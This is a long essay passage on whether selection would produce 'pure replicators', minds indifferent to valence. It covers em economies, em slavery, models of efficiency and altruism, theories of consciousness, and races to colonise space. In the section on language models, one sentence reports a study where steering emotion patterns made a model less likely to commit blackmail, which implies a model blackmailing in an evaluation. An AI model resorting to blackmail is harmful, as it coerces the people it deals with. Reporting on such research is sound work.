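Hanson's "dream time" essay places this forecast in a longer history. He argues that our era is unusual because people are rich enough to survive acting on false beliefs and on values that do nothing for their descendants. In his view, our distant ancestors could not survive many such mistakes, and our distant descendants won't be able to either. He argues at length that those descendants will live near subsistence. He also expects them to be "basically happy", but gives no argument for this.

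Research on human poverty only partly helps him. According to *Psychology of Poverty*, the dominant view for several decades was the Easterlin paradox. Richard Easterlin found that richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country, but his wider comparisons did not show the same pattern. If poverty hurts because people have less than their neighbours, it might hurt less when everyone is poor. However, Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports surveys in which people living on very little don't share the romantic view of such a life. Human poverty also comes with hunger and disease, which ems might never experience, so neither finding shows much about a mind that lacks only time off.

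Hanson returned to his 2009 essay in *Dreamtime Drift* (Overcoming Bias, 2024). By then his main concern was cultural drift, his term for cultures becoming less well adapted as variety and selection among them decline. He still thought that behaviour had become less adaptive than in the past, but he admitted that he had not reflected much on "how hard and painful" a return to stronger selection might be. People could suffer a great deal during that return and still be happy once they had adapted to it, a distinction the earlier essay did not make.

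### Stimulants, reward switches and an economy without customers

Alexander accepts much of what Hanson predicts but doesn't share his calm about it. He points out that the society in Aldous Huxley's dystopian novel *Brave New World* also has low crime, plenty of food and full employment. Judging only by how well lives go for those who live them, as utilitarians do, he finds it hard to object to ems who are really happy working eighteen hours a day. He objects anyway, because he is determined to defend values that he calls provincial and arbitrary. He also thinks that people who claim to approve of whatever their descendants will value are usually imagining values slightly more progressive than their own.

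Alexander expects changes to em minds to go much further than Hanson does. Hanson allows for small adjustments and suggests that ems might suppress their sexual desires to save time and attention. Alexander would expect this almost immediately, with worse changes to follow. Employers could give every worker the equivalent of a permanent dose of a stimulant such as Adderall, applied only to the parts of the brain where it helped. An em whose thoughts strayed to philosophy would get a larger dose. The brain's reward centres could also be switched on at will. An em that controlled the switch would no longer need leisure, because it could feel pleasure whenever it liked. If its employer controlled the switch, the em might never want to think of anything except its task, which Alexander regards as worse than slavery.

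Alexander places such ems close to what he calls an ascended economy, an idea he took from the writer Nick Land. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht and its customers drive their children to football. He then replaces the staff with robots and the inventor and chief executive with algorithms, which makes the company more profitable. Next he replaces the shareholders with automated banks, and the drivers with lorries carrying raw materials to other automated companies. Each step increases efficiency, and the final economy grows as fast as ever without serving anyone. In a follow-up, *Ascended Economy*, he acknowledged that many people had questioned this and tried to expand on the idea.

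Alexander thinks an economy of fully adjusted ems would hardly differ from that one, even if the workers were still conscious. At best, he says, generous use of the reward switch would make it a weak version of a universe converted into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on their motivation. A wandering mind notices problems and opportunities that a focused one misses. People who attend only to their tasks often lose out to colleagues who cultivate allies, and love and sex help people form and keep relationships. These capacities evolved because they made our ancestors more competitive, so Hanson expects the em economy to repair and reuse them rather than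 discard them and start again.

Hanson also used Alexander as an example. Alexander had a demanding full-time job and also wrote long essays, which left him little time for leisure. Hanson thought an em economy would have demand for many copies of him with few changes, and doubted that drugs to make him forget sex and daydream less would make him more productive overall. He asked why, if we admire people like that today, we would see no value in ems who live the same way.

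A reader of that post pointed out that a small gain in efficiency could displace them. If someone modified one em to do the same work with 10% less processing power, its copies could take over an industry. In the model with the musicians, this would be slow. In a population that doubles every month, a type with a 10% handicap would take about eleven years to fall from 99% to 1%, far longer than Hanson's entire em era. But it would be much faster at subsistence wages. Once the wage only just covers the running costs of the cheaper em, it no longer covers those of the other, and an employer can replace the other at once.

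Hanson's defence therefore works only if leisure, friendship and idle thought earn at least as much as they cost and have no cheaper substitute. That is plausible for minds copied whole from human brains by people who understand them too poorly to do more than tinker. It becomes less plausible as the tinkering improves. Alexander notes that ems would speed up brain science enormously, since researchers could experiment on thousands of identical copies and restore any that went wrong. Hanson disclaimed any "long term assurances". His forecast covers the early em era and Bostrom's scenarios describe what could happen much later, so the two are compatible.

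### Whether employers would rule by fear

Caplan thought Hanson was wrong about what kind of people ems would be copied from. Hanson reasons that ems will behave as humans do because they are copies of humans, but he also says that employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample. Caplan asked in Bet On It why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people available, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, reports that he later said at least 90% of the book's details were wrong if he was right about this and about slavery.

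Caplan argues that ems would be enslaved because most people, and so most legal systems, would not regard them as human. Humans would at first decide whom to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in, and without moral or legal barriers they would follow their own interests. He thinks the only selfish reason not to enslave a docile worker is uncertainty about what the worker can do. For example, an owner who threatens to kill every slave below the 90th percentile of output has to kill nine slaves in ten. By testing copies of an em, an owner could learn exactly what it could do and threaten it with terrible pain for doing any less. Caplan expects no rebellion, since owners would breed ems for docility as farmers breed animals.

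Hanson replied that threats of pain seem to work only for the most routine and physical jobs, whereas most ems would do complex work that needs initiative and careful thought. Caplan answered on Econlib that this evidence comes from workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly in fear of their lives. This is only one case, and they may have had motives other than fear. But Caplan's objection does apply to Hanson's comparison with the most productive people alive today, because they are free to leave.

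Hanson also reviewed historical evidence in Overcoming Bias. By his figures, slaves made up about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and in the American South. In mines and on plantations, owners controlled nearly everything a slave did and used pain freely. Slaves in complex jobs, where motivation and sabotage mattered more, often had some discretion and kept part of what they earned. Most em jobs would resemble the complex ones, so he expects full control to be inefficient for them. He found no sign that employers or slave owners had put much weight on docility, and reports that docility goes together with neuroticism, which makes workers less productive.

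Low wages might also protect ems from slavery. Alexander reports Hanson's view that there is little to gain from enslaving someone who will work for subsistence pay anyway. One reader of the slavery essay argued that if ems earned 0.1% more than their running costs, an owner who spent that 0.1% on watching them would have nothing left. McCluskey doubted that humans could watch ems effectively. A human owner who checked on an ordinary em once a day would be checking only once every three or four years of the em's own time.

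Hanson concedes, however, that slaves on plantations plausibly produced more under the threat of pain, even though they were worse off. He also accepts that a few em jobs might suit full control of the worker, and that if the law allowed slavery and someone enslaved a single productive em, its copies could fill every such job. Selection among employers would favour whatever raised output, which Hanson argues is usually kindness, but the plantations show that it isn't always.

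None of this troubles Caplan, who doesn't believe that ems would be conscious. He calls his scenario a great outcome because he thinks ems would feel "no more pain than paper in a paper-shredder" and humans would be fabulously rich. Dan Hill, another reader, asked which part of the brain one would have to leave out to make an em that could perfectly substitute for a human mind but had no experiences. If Hill is right to doubt that this is possible, the ems in Caplan's scenario would suffer on an enormous scale.

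The rich humans also matter because they could keep paying for art and idleness after the ems no longer could. Caplan calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over one human year would be about 40%. He thinks docile ems would pose no threat, but Hanson's more human ones might. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope of human survival, not a guarantee.

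### Whether they would enjoy the work, and whether that is enough

Selection for productive workers acts on how they feel only so far as their feelings affect output. Assadi's list of ways digital minds might become better at their jobs includes both more joy in the work and more fear of doing it badly. Selection could favor either. Joy has an advantage in work that needs curiosity and goodwill, and Hanson expects most ems to do this kind of work. Fear might do well where the work is repetitive and easy to check, which is how Bostrom describes the work of his drudges.

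Choosing people who want to work does not guarantee joy either. Hanson discussed research showing that people often choose what they expect to make them less happy, such as money over sleep or a useful internship over an interesting one. Caplan quoted that post to disagree with it in Bet On It's *The Opposite of What Robin Says*. An employer who looked for ems that always chose more work might get minds that felt driven rather than content. Alexander's reward switch could make the work feel wonderful to them, but only if employers found that pleasure got better results than craving.

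If the ems enjoy their work, that nearly settles the matter for Hanson, who sees no reason to value an absorbed and capable worker less than someone on holiday. Alexander thinks a mind that enjoys a single task but can no longer think of anything else lacks most of what he wants from the future. Bostrom's view falls between theirs. He values activities enjoyed for their own sake, including scientific discovery and parenting, which many people would call work. He would find it hard to call Hanson's ems joyless if they were absorbed in difficult problems and fond of their colleagues.

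Those ems could still be pure replicators. If every break, friendship and love affair led to enough extra output to make up for the time and resources it used, and the output went into survival and more copies, these pleasures would serve replication, as a bird's song does when it attracts a mate. Alexander's drugged and single-minded em would be a pure replicator too. Many people would gladly live the life with breaks, friendship and love, but it would last only as long as nobody found a cheaper way to get the same work done.

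## Minds indifferent to pleasure and pain

An em that loves its work and an em that dreads punishment may produce the same output at the same cost. An employer who looks only at output has no reason to prefer either. Andrés Gómez-Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute made such indifference central to his definition of a pure replicator. *The Universal Plot* describes an intelligence that doesn't care about the valence (pleasantness or unpleasantness) of its own conscious states or anyone else's. It would accept continuous suffering, for itself or others, if that helped it survive and reproduce. He first proposed the definition in *Wireheading Done Right* (2016), an essay about beings that change their own reward systems to be happy all the time.

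An agent indifferent to pleasure and pain may still have feelings, but it gives them no weight when it chooses. This is hard to imagine in a single mind. Iwan Williams (2026) explains in *Do bots feel bad?* that an unpleasant state normally motivates whoever is in it to make it stop, although other motives can outweigh that one. The definition of a pure replicator makes more sense if what is indifferent is whatever determines which minds exist and what they do. Gómez-Emilsson thinks our genes are presumably pure replicators, even though the minds they gave rise to can love, philosophise and care about suffering.

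This argument uses four of his seven background assumptions: conscious experience is real, it can in principle be quantified, its valence depends on its structure, and natural selection works at every level of organisation. The first three imply that there is a fact about how good or bad a system's experience is. The fourth extends the argument from genes to programs and civilisations. He acknowledges that many people dispute whether valence is an objective property that anyone could compute.

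### Choosing the most efficient system

The formal argument concerns an agent choosing a system to do a job. The system might be a computer, a brain or an emulated mind, and it turns an input i into an output o. Gómez-Emilsson writes e(o|i, s, c) for the efficiency with which system s does this under physical constraints c, such as temperature and available materials. He writes v(s|i) for the valence of the system's state when it receives that input. The agent has a utility function U and chooses the system with the highest expected utility, which we can write as:

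E[U] = Σ P(i) × U(e(o|i, s, c), v(s|i))

The sum runs over all the inputs the system will have to handle, and P(i) is the probability of input i. He calls an agent altruistic if its utility rises with pleasant valence and falls with unpleasant valence. An indifferent agent's utility depends only on e.

Suppose system A scores 100 for efficiency and −5 for valence, while system B scores 98 and +5. The indifferent agent chooses A. An altruist that adds half the valence score to the efficiency score gets 97.5 for A and 100.5 for B, so it chooses B and gives up 2% in efficiency. If this choice also makes altruists copy themselves 2% more slowly, they would fall from 99% of the population to 1% in about 460 generations, half the time the musicians took.

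Gómez-Emilsson concludes that evolution pushes intelligences to become pure replicators in the long run. However, the altruist is at a disadvantage only when it chooses a less efficient system. If B also scored 100, the altruist could choose it without losing efficiency. An agent that used valence only to break ties between equally efficient systems would have no disadvantage, apart from the effort of finding out which one felt better. Selection in this model removes the willingness to give up efficiency for the sake of valence, but not all concern for valence.

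### Whether altruism costs copies

Gómez-Emilsson also makes the argument conditional, saying pure replicators will survive better "as long as the chances of reproducing do not depend on their altruism". Among animals and people, those chances often do depend on altruism.

One reason to treat others well is reciprocity, which can benefit those who practise it, as it did Tit for Tat players in Sigmund's repeated game. But a Tit for Tat player doesn't need to care how its partner feels, so a pure replicator could play the same strategy. Reciprocity also protects only those who can return or withhold a favour, so it doesn't protect a module that can't slow down or sabotage a job. A worker that can do either has some protection, because bad treatment lowers its efficiency score.

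Altruism is more likely to survive when agents choose partners they can trust. People prefer partners who will keep a promise even when nobody is watching, and someone who cares about others is more likely to do so. Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, notes that emotions show cooperative partners each other's inner states and secure bonds between them. If concern for others is visible and hard to fake, agents that have it could gain enough partners to offset what they lose by helping others. But the kind of auditor Bostrom imagined might certify that a software mind keeps its contracts even if the mind doesn't care about anyone's experience.

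Selection between groups can also favour altruists, even when they do worse than their neighbours in every group. Take two groups of 100 agents. Each indifferent member multiplies by 1 plus the share of altruists in its group, because altruists help everyone around them. Each altruist multiplies by 0.1 less, which is the cost of helping. After one round:

| | Altruists | Indifferent agents | Altruists' share |
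|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80 → 136 | 20 → 36 | 80% → 79% |
| Second group | 20 → 22 | 80 → 96 | 20% → 19% |
| Both together | 100 → 158 | 100 → 132 | 50% → 54% |

The altruists' share falls within both groups but rises overall, because the group with more altruists grows faster. The rise lasts only if new groups keep forming in which altruists mostly live with other altruists. Otherwise their share keeps falling within each group until the indifferent agents replace them everywhere.

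Gómez-Emilsson considers environments that reward altruism and doubts that they would last. An environment that doesn't reward altruism may produce much more efficient entities than a similar one that does, and these entities may then invade and destroy whatever was providing the reward. He therefore suggests looking for environments that reward altruism by their very nature, so that similar ones without the reward either don't exist or collapse before non-altruists can evolve. His doubt assumes that rewarding altruism leaves a group worse off overall. In the table it leaves the group better off, and nobody has shown which case is typical of advanced minds.

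He also lists reasons for hope, as of 2017. A large part of the economy sells pleasant experiences, many people are willing to cooperate to avoid a catastrophe, and happy people are more motivated and productive. The first reason requires customers who want to feel good, and Alexander's ascended economy would have none. The third doesn't depend on altruism, since an employer indifferent to happiness would also choose happy workers if they produced more. He still expects all future entities to be pure replicators by default unless a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, forms early. But he allows that several stable ecosystems may be possible, with different uses for conscious states.

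Reciprocity, trust and group selection therefore weaken his conclusion but do not overturn it. They can preserve helpful behaviour and, in some cases, the concern that motivates it. They have the least effect on minds that other agents use as tools, out of sight and with no power to bargain, and his formal model is about the choice of such tools.

### Three possible worlds

Even if indifferent agents won, we could not tell from that alone how their world would feel. Gómez-Emilsson asks whether they would have a use for "valence gradients", differences in pleasantness that steer a system, as increasing pain steers a hand away from a flame. Pleasure and pain both helped our genes spread, so each must be useful under at least some conditions. But evolution could only modify existing animals, and a fully optimised mind might work differently.

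In the best world he imagines, only pleasant gradients have a computational advantage over every alternative. Pure replicators would produce enormous amounts of bliss without caring about it. He says such luck would probably make him believe in a benevolent God, or in a simulation. In the worst world, only unpleasant gradients have that advantage, and every being would eventually be either unconscious or a piece of "dolorium", the opposite of hedonium. He thinks it is much more likely that both kinds of gradient are useful in some contexts.

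The agents in the first two worlds can be exactly alike. Suppose the most efficient system for every job has an efficiency, e, of 100 in both worlds, but its valence is +10 in one and −10 in the other. An agent whose utility depends only on e chooses that system in both worlds, filling one with bliss and the other with misery.

In the mixed world, the average valence depends on which tasks need doing. If 60% of all computing works best at a valence of +5 and 40% works best at −10, the average is −1. If the proportions were 80% and 20%, it would be +2. Gómez-Emilsson thinks that finding out which tasks favour pleasant states could be extremely important, because people could then promote the technologies and cultures that rely on those tasks. He also warns that this knowledge might be extremely dangerous.

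Efficiency might also not determine how pleasant or unpleasant a mind's experiences are overall. If a system responds only to differences between better and worse feelings, a scale from mild to intense pleasure could guide it as well as a scale from agony to relief, because adding the same amount to every option leaves their order unchanged. Even a slight preference for happier minds could then be enough to make them happier, since acting on it would not reduce efficiency. Pleasure could not replace pain in this way if some jobs need a state so unpleasant that it interrupts everything else.

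The philosopher David Pearce expects such a preference to shape the next stage of human evolution. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), which Gómez-Emilsson quotes, Pearce predicts that parents will choose their children's gene variants for their expected effects on behaviour, first by screening embryos and later by using gene therapy and designing whole zygotes. Few parents want a depressive child, so each generation would have a higher hedonic set-point, the level of mood to which a person tends to return. Gómez-Emilsson adds that this set-point is at least partly genetic, and that avoiding some variants of the gene SCN9A would greatly reduce the number of people with needless chronic pain.

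Parents who choose this way are altruists in Gómez-Emilsson's sense, and they would be changing which genes get copied. The prospect is plausible while most parents take part, but differences in family size could turn them into a minority. If families that screened for happiness had 10% fewer children than families that didn't, and children followed their parents' practice, the screening families would go from 99% of the population to 1% in about 2,300 years. Pearce's reasons also mix happiness with success. He says parents won't want a "low-status" child, and he imagines children faster than Usain Bolt and smarter than Einstein. Parents competing over achievement might select for contentment only to the extent that contented people achieve more.

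### Function or physical make-up

Gómez-Emilsson allows that a fully optimised mind may not need consciousness. A mind without it would resemble the unconscious modules in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario. Whether selection would produce such minds depends partly on what makes something conscious.

According to functionalists, what a system feels depends on the algorithms it runs. A perfect emulation of a brain would feel what the brain felt, whatever hardware it used. A more efficient system that did the same job by different steps might feel something else, or nothing. Functionalists usually deny, for instance, that a vast look-up table with a stored answer for every input would be conscious, even if its answers were indistinguishable from a person's. On this view, pure replicators would keep pleasure and pain if the algorithms that produce these feelings were also the most efficient for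 some task. Many functionalists associate pleasure and pain with reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards and penalties, but nobody has established which algorithms produce experience. Gómez-Emilsson also doubts that there is always a fact of the matter about which algorithm a physical system is running.

He prefers the view that experience is the intrinsic nature of physical matter. On this view, two systems could run the same algorithm and give the same answers while only one was conscious. This makes it easier to imagine a civilisation losing consciousness. If it moved its minds to cheaper hardware made of the wrong material, all experience could end, and the loss would be hard to notice because the minds could still do and say the same things.

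This also makes it puzzling that evolution produced conscious animals. Selection acts on what an organism does, so it can favour conscious matter only if that matter does something useful. Ryan Williams (2025) raises a related puzzle in *Qualia & Natural Selection*. Even if the world is made of felt qualities, they might have had nothing to do with what organisms need. He derives formal conditions under which selection could make felt qualities correspond to those needs.

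Gómez-Emilsson answers that conscious states help to process information. His example is Pearce's theory that each moment of consciousness is a single quantum state, which brains use to solve some problems with less energy. He admits that the theory seems exceedingly unlikely, since the brain is too hot for such states to last, but thinks it deserves attention because it makes testable predictions. Pure replicators would build conscious matter for any computing tasks it does better, and would otherwise have no reason to keep it.

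The two views also lead people to interpret the same evidence differently. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes several stances on consciousness. One treats consistent preferences and signs of liking or dislike as evidence that a system is conscious. Another gives overwhelming weight to biological similarity, which a computer could not easily have, however it behaved.

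### Whether consciousness gives an advantage

*The evolutionary functions of consciousness* (Fitch, Allen and Roskies, 2025), the editors' overview of a collection of articles on why consciousness evolved, describes several proposals. Consciousness might allow open-ended learning, help an animal choose between competing needs, or join recent events into a coherent present. The editors argue that selection acts only on outward effects. If felt experience has any function that nothing else can perform, then a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves exactly like us but feels nothing, is impossible.

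Their evidence is indirect. They point out that people with disturbances of consciousness often function badly, which suggests that normal consciousness is useful. But illness and injury also damage unconscious processing, so the comparison doesn't show how much feeling contributes. Some of the research they describe is evidence against this. People with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex, respond to things they deny seeing. Nicholas Humphrey, one of the contributors, worked with a monkey called Helen who had lost her visual cortex but could still use sight to guide her behaviour rather well.

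Even if consciousness were proven to give animals an advantage, it might not give designed minds one. Fitch and colleagues compare consciousness to birds' feathers, which work very well for flight, although bats and aeroplanes fly without them. Consciousness could likewise be one way to learn and decide, and a pure replicator might find another that uses fewer resources.

There is a stronger case that valence is indispensable, if we define it by its function. Carruthers, in *On Valence*, describes a growing view that valence is the common currency of intuitive decisions, letting an animal weigh hunger against danger. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) argues that any adaptive system must compute valence. It finds a rudimentary form in single cells that move towards helpful chemicals and away from harmful ones, though few people would infer from these movements that the cells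 feel pleasure. Pure replicators in a changing environment would presumably need some such signal too, but it might not be felt.

Mikhalevich asks what would follow if selection had favoured valence and consciousness had merely come with it. If valence is a felt quality, it can't occur without consciousness. If it is a representation of value, as Carruthers argues, it can occur without being felt, and consciousness may be a by-product of how brains compute value. Machines that compute value differently might then lack it. She also points out that we have no independent evidence that consciousness is complex or resource-intensive. Selection would not favour removing a by-product that uses no resources, so the prediction that efficient minds would lose consciousness depends on it using some, or on the most efficient design happening to lack it.

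*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) argues that feeling is an inherently conscious function, so no system could perform it unconsciously, though other emotional functions may not need consciousness. If this is right and pure replicators need that function, they would have feelings. But *Pondering "consciousness"* (2025), a critique of the November collection, objects that the collection's contributors describe what organisms can do without explaining why any of it is felt. The same objection applies here, because calling a function "feeling" doesn't show that an efficient machine would need to perform it.

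Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025), in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, argue that machines can do without at least one part of consciousness, the awareness that something is happening here and now. Early animals evolved automatic reactions to threats. Mammals later gained the ability to imagine possible futures, using some of the same brain circuits that handle real perception, so an imagined predator could have set off a real fight-or-flight response. The brain needed a way to mark what was happening in the present so that it could suppress its reflexes while it planned. Engineers can build a planner without such reflexes, and Sritriratanarak and Garcia conclude that it could have any level of intelligence without this awareness.

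They argue from a formal model and report no experiment. They define experiential awareness as the ability to tell the present from the past and the imagined, and they take no position on whether it is felt. If a machine lacked this ability, we still would not know whether it could suffer. They also argue that machines without it are possible, but this does not show that such machines would be the most efficient. Emulated minds would start with the reflexes of the brains they came from, so they would need this awareness too until someone redesigned them.

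Some parts of consciousness may well persist while others disappear. Newen and Montemayor (2025) propose in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* that basic arousal alarms the body, general alertness supports learning and decisions, and reflexive self-consciousness has a separate function. A mind with no body to protect might keep general alertness and lose basic arousal. De Weerd and Dung (2025), in *How to Live in the Moment*, argue more generally against making evolution the primary basis for theories of consciousness.

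Language models offer a more direct test, because engineers train them for performance and they have no animal ancestors. Iwan Williams reviews three recent studies that report something like valence in them. In one, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found internal patterns for 171 emotion concepts. The main dimension along which these patterns varied correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. In another, Han and colleagues trained a small model to find rewarded tiles and avoid penalised ones in a maze. Its internal patterns for the two kinds of tile were nearly opposite, and they also tracked success and failure on unrelated problems such as mathematics. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for penalised tiles, the model backtracked and refused more often and reported less confidence. Strengthening it had the same effects in a copy that had not been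 trained on the maze, so the training seems to have made use of something already in the model.

Williams accepts that these states vary in degree and respond systematically to events, but he finds little evidence that they make a model seek more of one state and less of another, as pleasure and pain do. In the Anthropic study, strengthening either the "happy" or the "sad" pattern made the model less likely to commit blackmail. The states could be preferences, judgements about value or part of playing a character. They also don't show that valence is useful to efficient minds in general, since language models learn from human writing and may have picked up its emotional patterns even if those patterns serve no purpose in the model.

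## A race to settle space

Nearly all the matter and energy that minds could ever use lies outside the solar system, and nobody owns it yet. Economists call a resource that anyone may take a commons. Users tend to exhaust a commons quickly, because whatever one of them saves another can take. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applied this reasoning to space colonization. He wanted to know whether a wave of colonists could once have passed through our part of space, given the apparent absence of aliens, and he thought earlier writers had relied too much on their intuitions about what advanced societies would want. In his model, the wishes of the first colonists hardly matter in the long run, because the colonists at the edge of settled space will eventually be those who value whatever keeps them there.

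### Seeds, oases and a moving front

In Hanson's model, space is almost empty except for "oases", such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which gathers resources and launches new seeds towards oases farther out. Many seeds break down in flight or hit dust. Whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it. Hanson assumed nobody could enforce a claim to an empty oasis against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

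Leaving out the time a seed needs to slow down, a lineage advances at an average speed of

x / (s + x/v)

where x is the distance between stops, v is the speed of flight and s is the time a colony spends at an oasis before launching. Each colony leaves N/A surviving offspring on average, where N is the number of seeds it launches and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the trip. A longer stay pays for more seeds but delays the next hop. A longer flight saves stops but kills more seeds.

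Suppose a lineage stays 100 years at each oasis and then flies 50 light-years to the next at half the speed of light. Each generation takes 200 years, so the lineage advances at a quarter of the speed of light. If two seeds from each colony survive, the lineage has one more than it needs to keep advancing. A rival could leave after 80 years with fewer seeds, of which one survives, and would advance at about 0.278 of the speed of light. After 10,000 years, the rival would be about 280 light-years ahead and taking the empty oases. Whenever colonies have surplus offspring, some lineage can advance faster by leaving earlier with fewer seeds, so at a stable front only one of the seeds each colony launches survives, on average, to found another.

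Colonists at the front would also accept far fewer seeds if those seeds were tougher. If the risk per light-year is constant, a million seeds that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are four times as tough, would do as well as a trillion ordinary ones. Hanson also found that colonists at the front would not launch until growth at their oasis had begun to slow, because until then they would gain more than they lost by waiting. If the first colonists followed roughly the same strategy, they would not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth there slowed.

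Most lineages fall behind the front through bad luck. Their later generations find more oases occupied, stay longer at each one and care less about being close to the front. But they inherit the preferences of ancestors who lived at the front, so they still refuse to settle where growth is too slow. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

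Despite his paper's title, Hanson never estimated how many resources colonists would burn. His model leaves a lot unburned, and he used this to explain what astronomers see. A survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun found that matter around them intercepts less than 1% of each star's light. Perhaps colonists in a hurry wouldn't collect a star's light because they would take too long to recover the resources they put in. Some of the loss would then be resources spent on speed, and the rest would be resources left behind, which slower colonists could still take. Hanson thought that ignoring slower waves of colonists with different preferences was perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. A second wave moving at 79% of the speed of the first would cover about half the volume in the same time, because volume grows as the cube of distance.

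### Those who stay behind

Most of the colonised universe will eventually lie far behind the front, so what happens there largely determines what the future contains. Hanson discussed these regions again in his 2008 essay *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, which describes life about a million years from now, when technology has stopped improving and descendants of Earth have been racing outwards for hundreds of thousands of years. He gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants well.

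Life at the front is as hard as it is for most wild animals, with few resources for luxuries. Hanson thinks the colonists, like his ems, could still find value and happiness in it. Those who fall behind would trade a moderate speed for a small chance of a much higher one. If everyone behaved this way, travellers arriving long afterwards would find failed seeds and abandoned colonies at most oases.

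But a lineage can stay competitive for a long time while diverting a tiny fraction of its resources from the race. If it sometimes left a few colonists behind, even at rare oases, their descendants would soon fill the region and would be hard to remove. Interstellar travel takes so many resources that conquering a moderately developed oasis would use more than the conqueror gained, although long-range weapons might destroy one using few resources.

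Who lives in a region long after the front passes would therefore depend on which lineages at the front left someone behind, and how early. The race selects only weakly against leaving people behind, so Hanson expects the habits that determine who stays to be somewhat arbitrary. Those who stay might be musicians, or they might want only more colonies. He adds that later selection within these regions could favour some ways of life over others, but he does not predict which. Even so, intense selection at the front is not enough evidence that pure replicators would fill the space behind it.

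### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012 Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, asked what would happen if some colonists deliberately left people behind. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible, and their systems contain much less welfare, or even contain suffering. The Locusts are pure replicators, and the Eudaimonians are close to what Bostrom calls eudaemonic agents.

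Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive. They can expand as the Locusts do until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then spend resources on good lives. During the race, their sole handicap is the instructions that tell their probes to do this eventually. A probe already carries an artificial intelligence, star maps and designs for factories, so these instructions might add a billionth to its stored data. The data is in turn a small part of its mass. He suggested that the extra load might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by

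10,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000,000 = 0.01 light-years

which is less than four days' travel near the speed of light. Chance differences in the distances between stars, or in damage from collisions, would matter far more.

The trillionth is only illustrative, but published estimates make it look reasonable. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated that a diamond encoding bits with two isotopes of carbon could hold 5 × 10²² bits per gram. They assumed that the replicator, the part of the probe that builds copies at its destination, would have a mass of 30 grams. A trillion bits of instructions, or about 125 gigabytes, would then add less than a trillionth to the replicator's mass. If a probe travels at 99% of the speed of light, adding a trillionth to its mass without changing the launch energy would reduce its speed by only about a fiftieth of a trillionth. Even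 if practical storage were thousands of times heavier, the lag would be trivial.

### Why a finite universe and accurate copying matter

In an endless universe, any handicap would eventually decide the race. Over a trillion trillion light-years, Shulman's handicap of one part in a trillion would put the Eudaimonians a trillion light-years behind. The Locusts would surround them and take almost everything beyond. Likewise, in the replicator equation, a musician with even the smallest handicap eventually loses.

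A race in our universe could not go on that long, because space is expanding. Distant galaxies recede faster the farther away they are, so a traveller who left today could never reach most of the galaxies astronomers can see. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, gives a limit of about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light-years at present distances, even at the speed of light. Because of this limit, a small advantage in speed would gain only a little more territory, but a large one would still matter. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, probes launched at 99% of the speed of light could reach 4.1 billion galaxies, compared with about 760 million at 80%.

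Copying errors could also make the plan fail. Spiegelman's RNA lost its genes because copying errors produced shorter molecules, which selection favoured. A similar error could turn a Eudaimonian probe into a Locust. Shulman pointed out that computers can resist such errors far better than living things do, by comparing several stored copies of a file and using codes that detect and repair errors.

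Suppose a probe carries a trillion bits of instructions and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping during a voyage. A single copy would arrive with about a million errors. With three copies and a majority vote on each bit, an error survives only if at least two copies flip in the same place, which would happen about three times in the whole file. With nine copies, at least five would have to flip in the same place. The chance of even one uncorrected error across the 165 billion probes in Armstrong and Sandberg's largest plan would then be about 1 in 50,000. Nine copies stored in diamond would add only a few trillionths to the mass of a 30-gram replicator.

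This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. A burst of radiation could damage every copy at once, and a fault in the program that compares them could spread unnoticed. Error correction also preserves the founders' original traits, so Locusts would remain Locusts. It removes one source of variation, but selection could still act on differences among the founders.

How often probes copy themselves also matters, because their goals could change with each generation. Armstrong and Sandberg argued that two or three generations would be enough to settle every reachable star. A probe can coast to a distant galaxy almost as easily as to a near one, so it need not stop on the way. Hanson's 2008 essay instead assumes that nobody can build a seed able to cross a million light-years quickly and reliably in one voyage. With stops every 50 light-years, a lineage would need about 2,000 generations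 to cross the Milky Way's 100,000 light-years.

The choice between them depends partly on dust. The number of probes needed for one to arrive grows exponentially with distance, so doubling the distance squares the number. In Armstrong and Sandberg's worst case for intergalactic space, about 31 probes were needed for one to survive, which they rounded up to 40. Twice that distance would take more than 900. Sandberg said in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that dust between galaxies seems thin, but that in some directions within the plane of our galaxy a fast spacecraft would probably hit a grain. Long hops therefore look more plausible between galaxies than within them.

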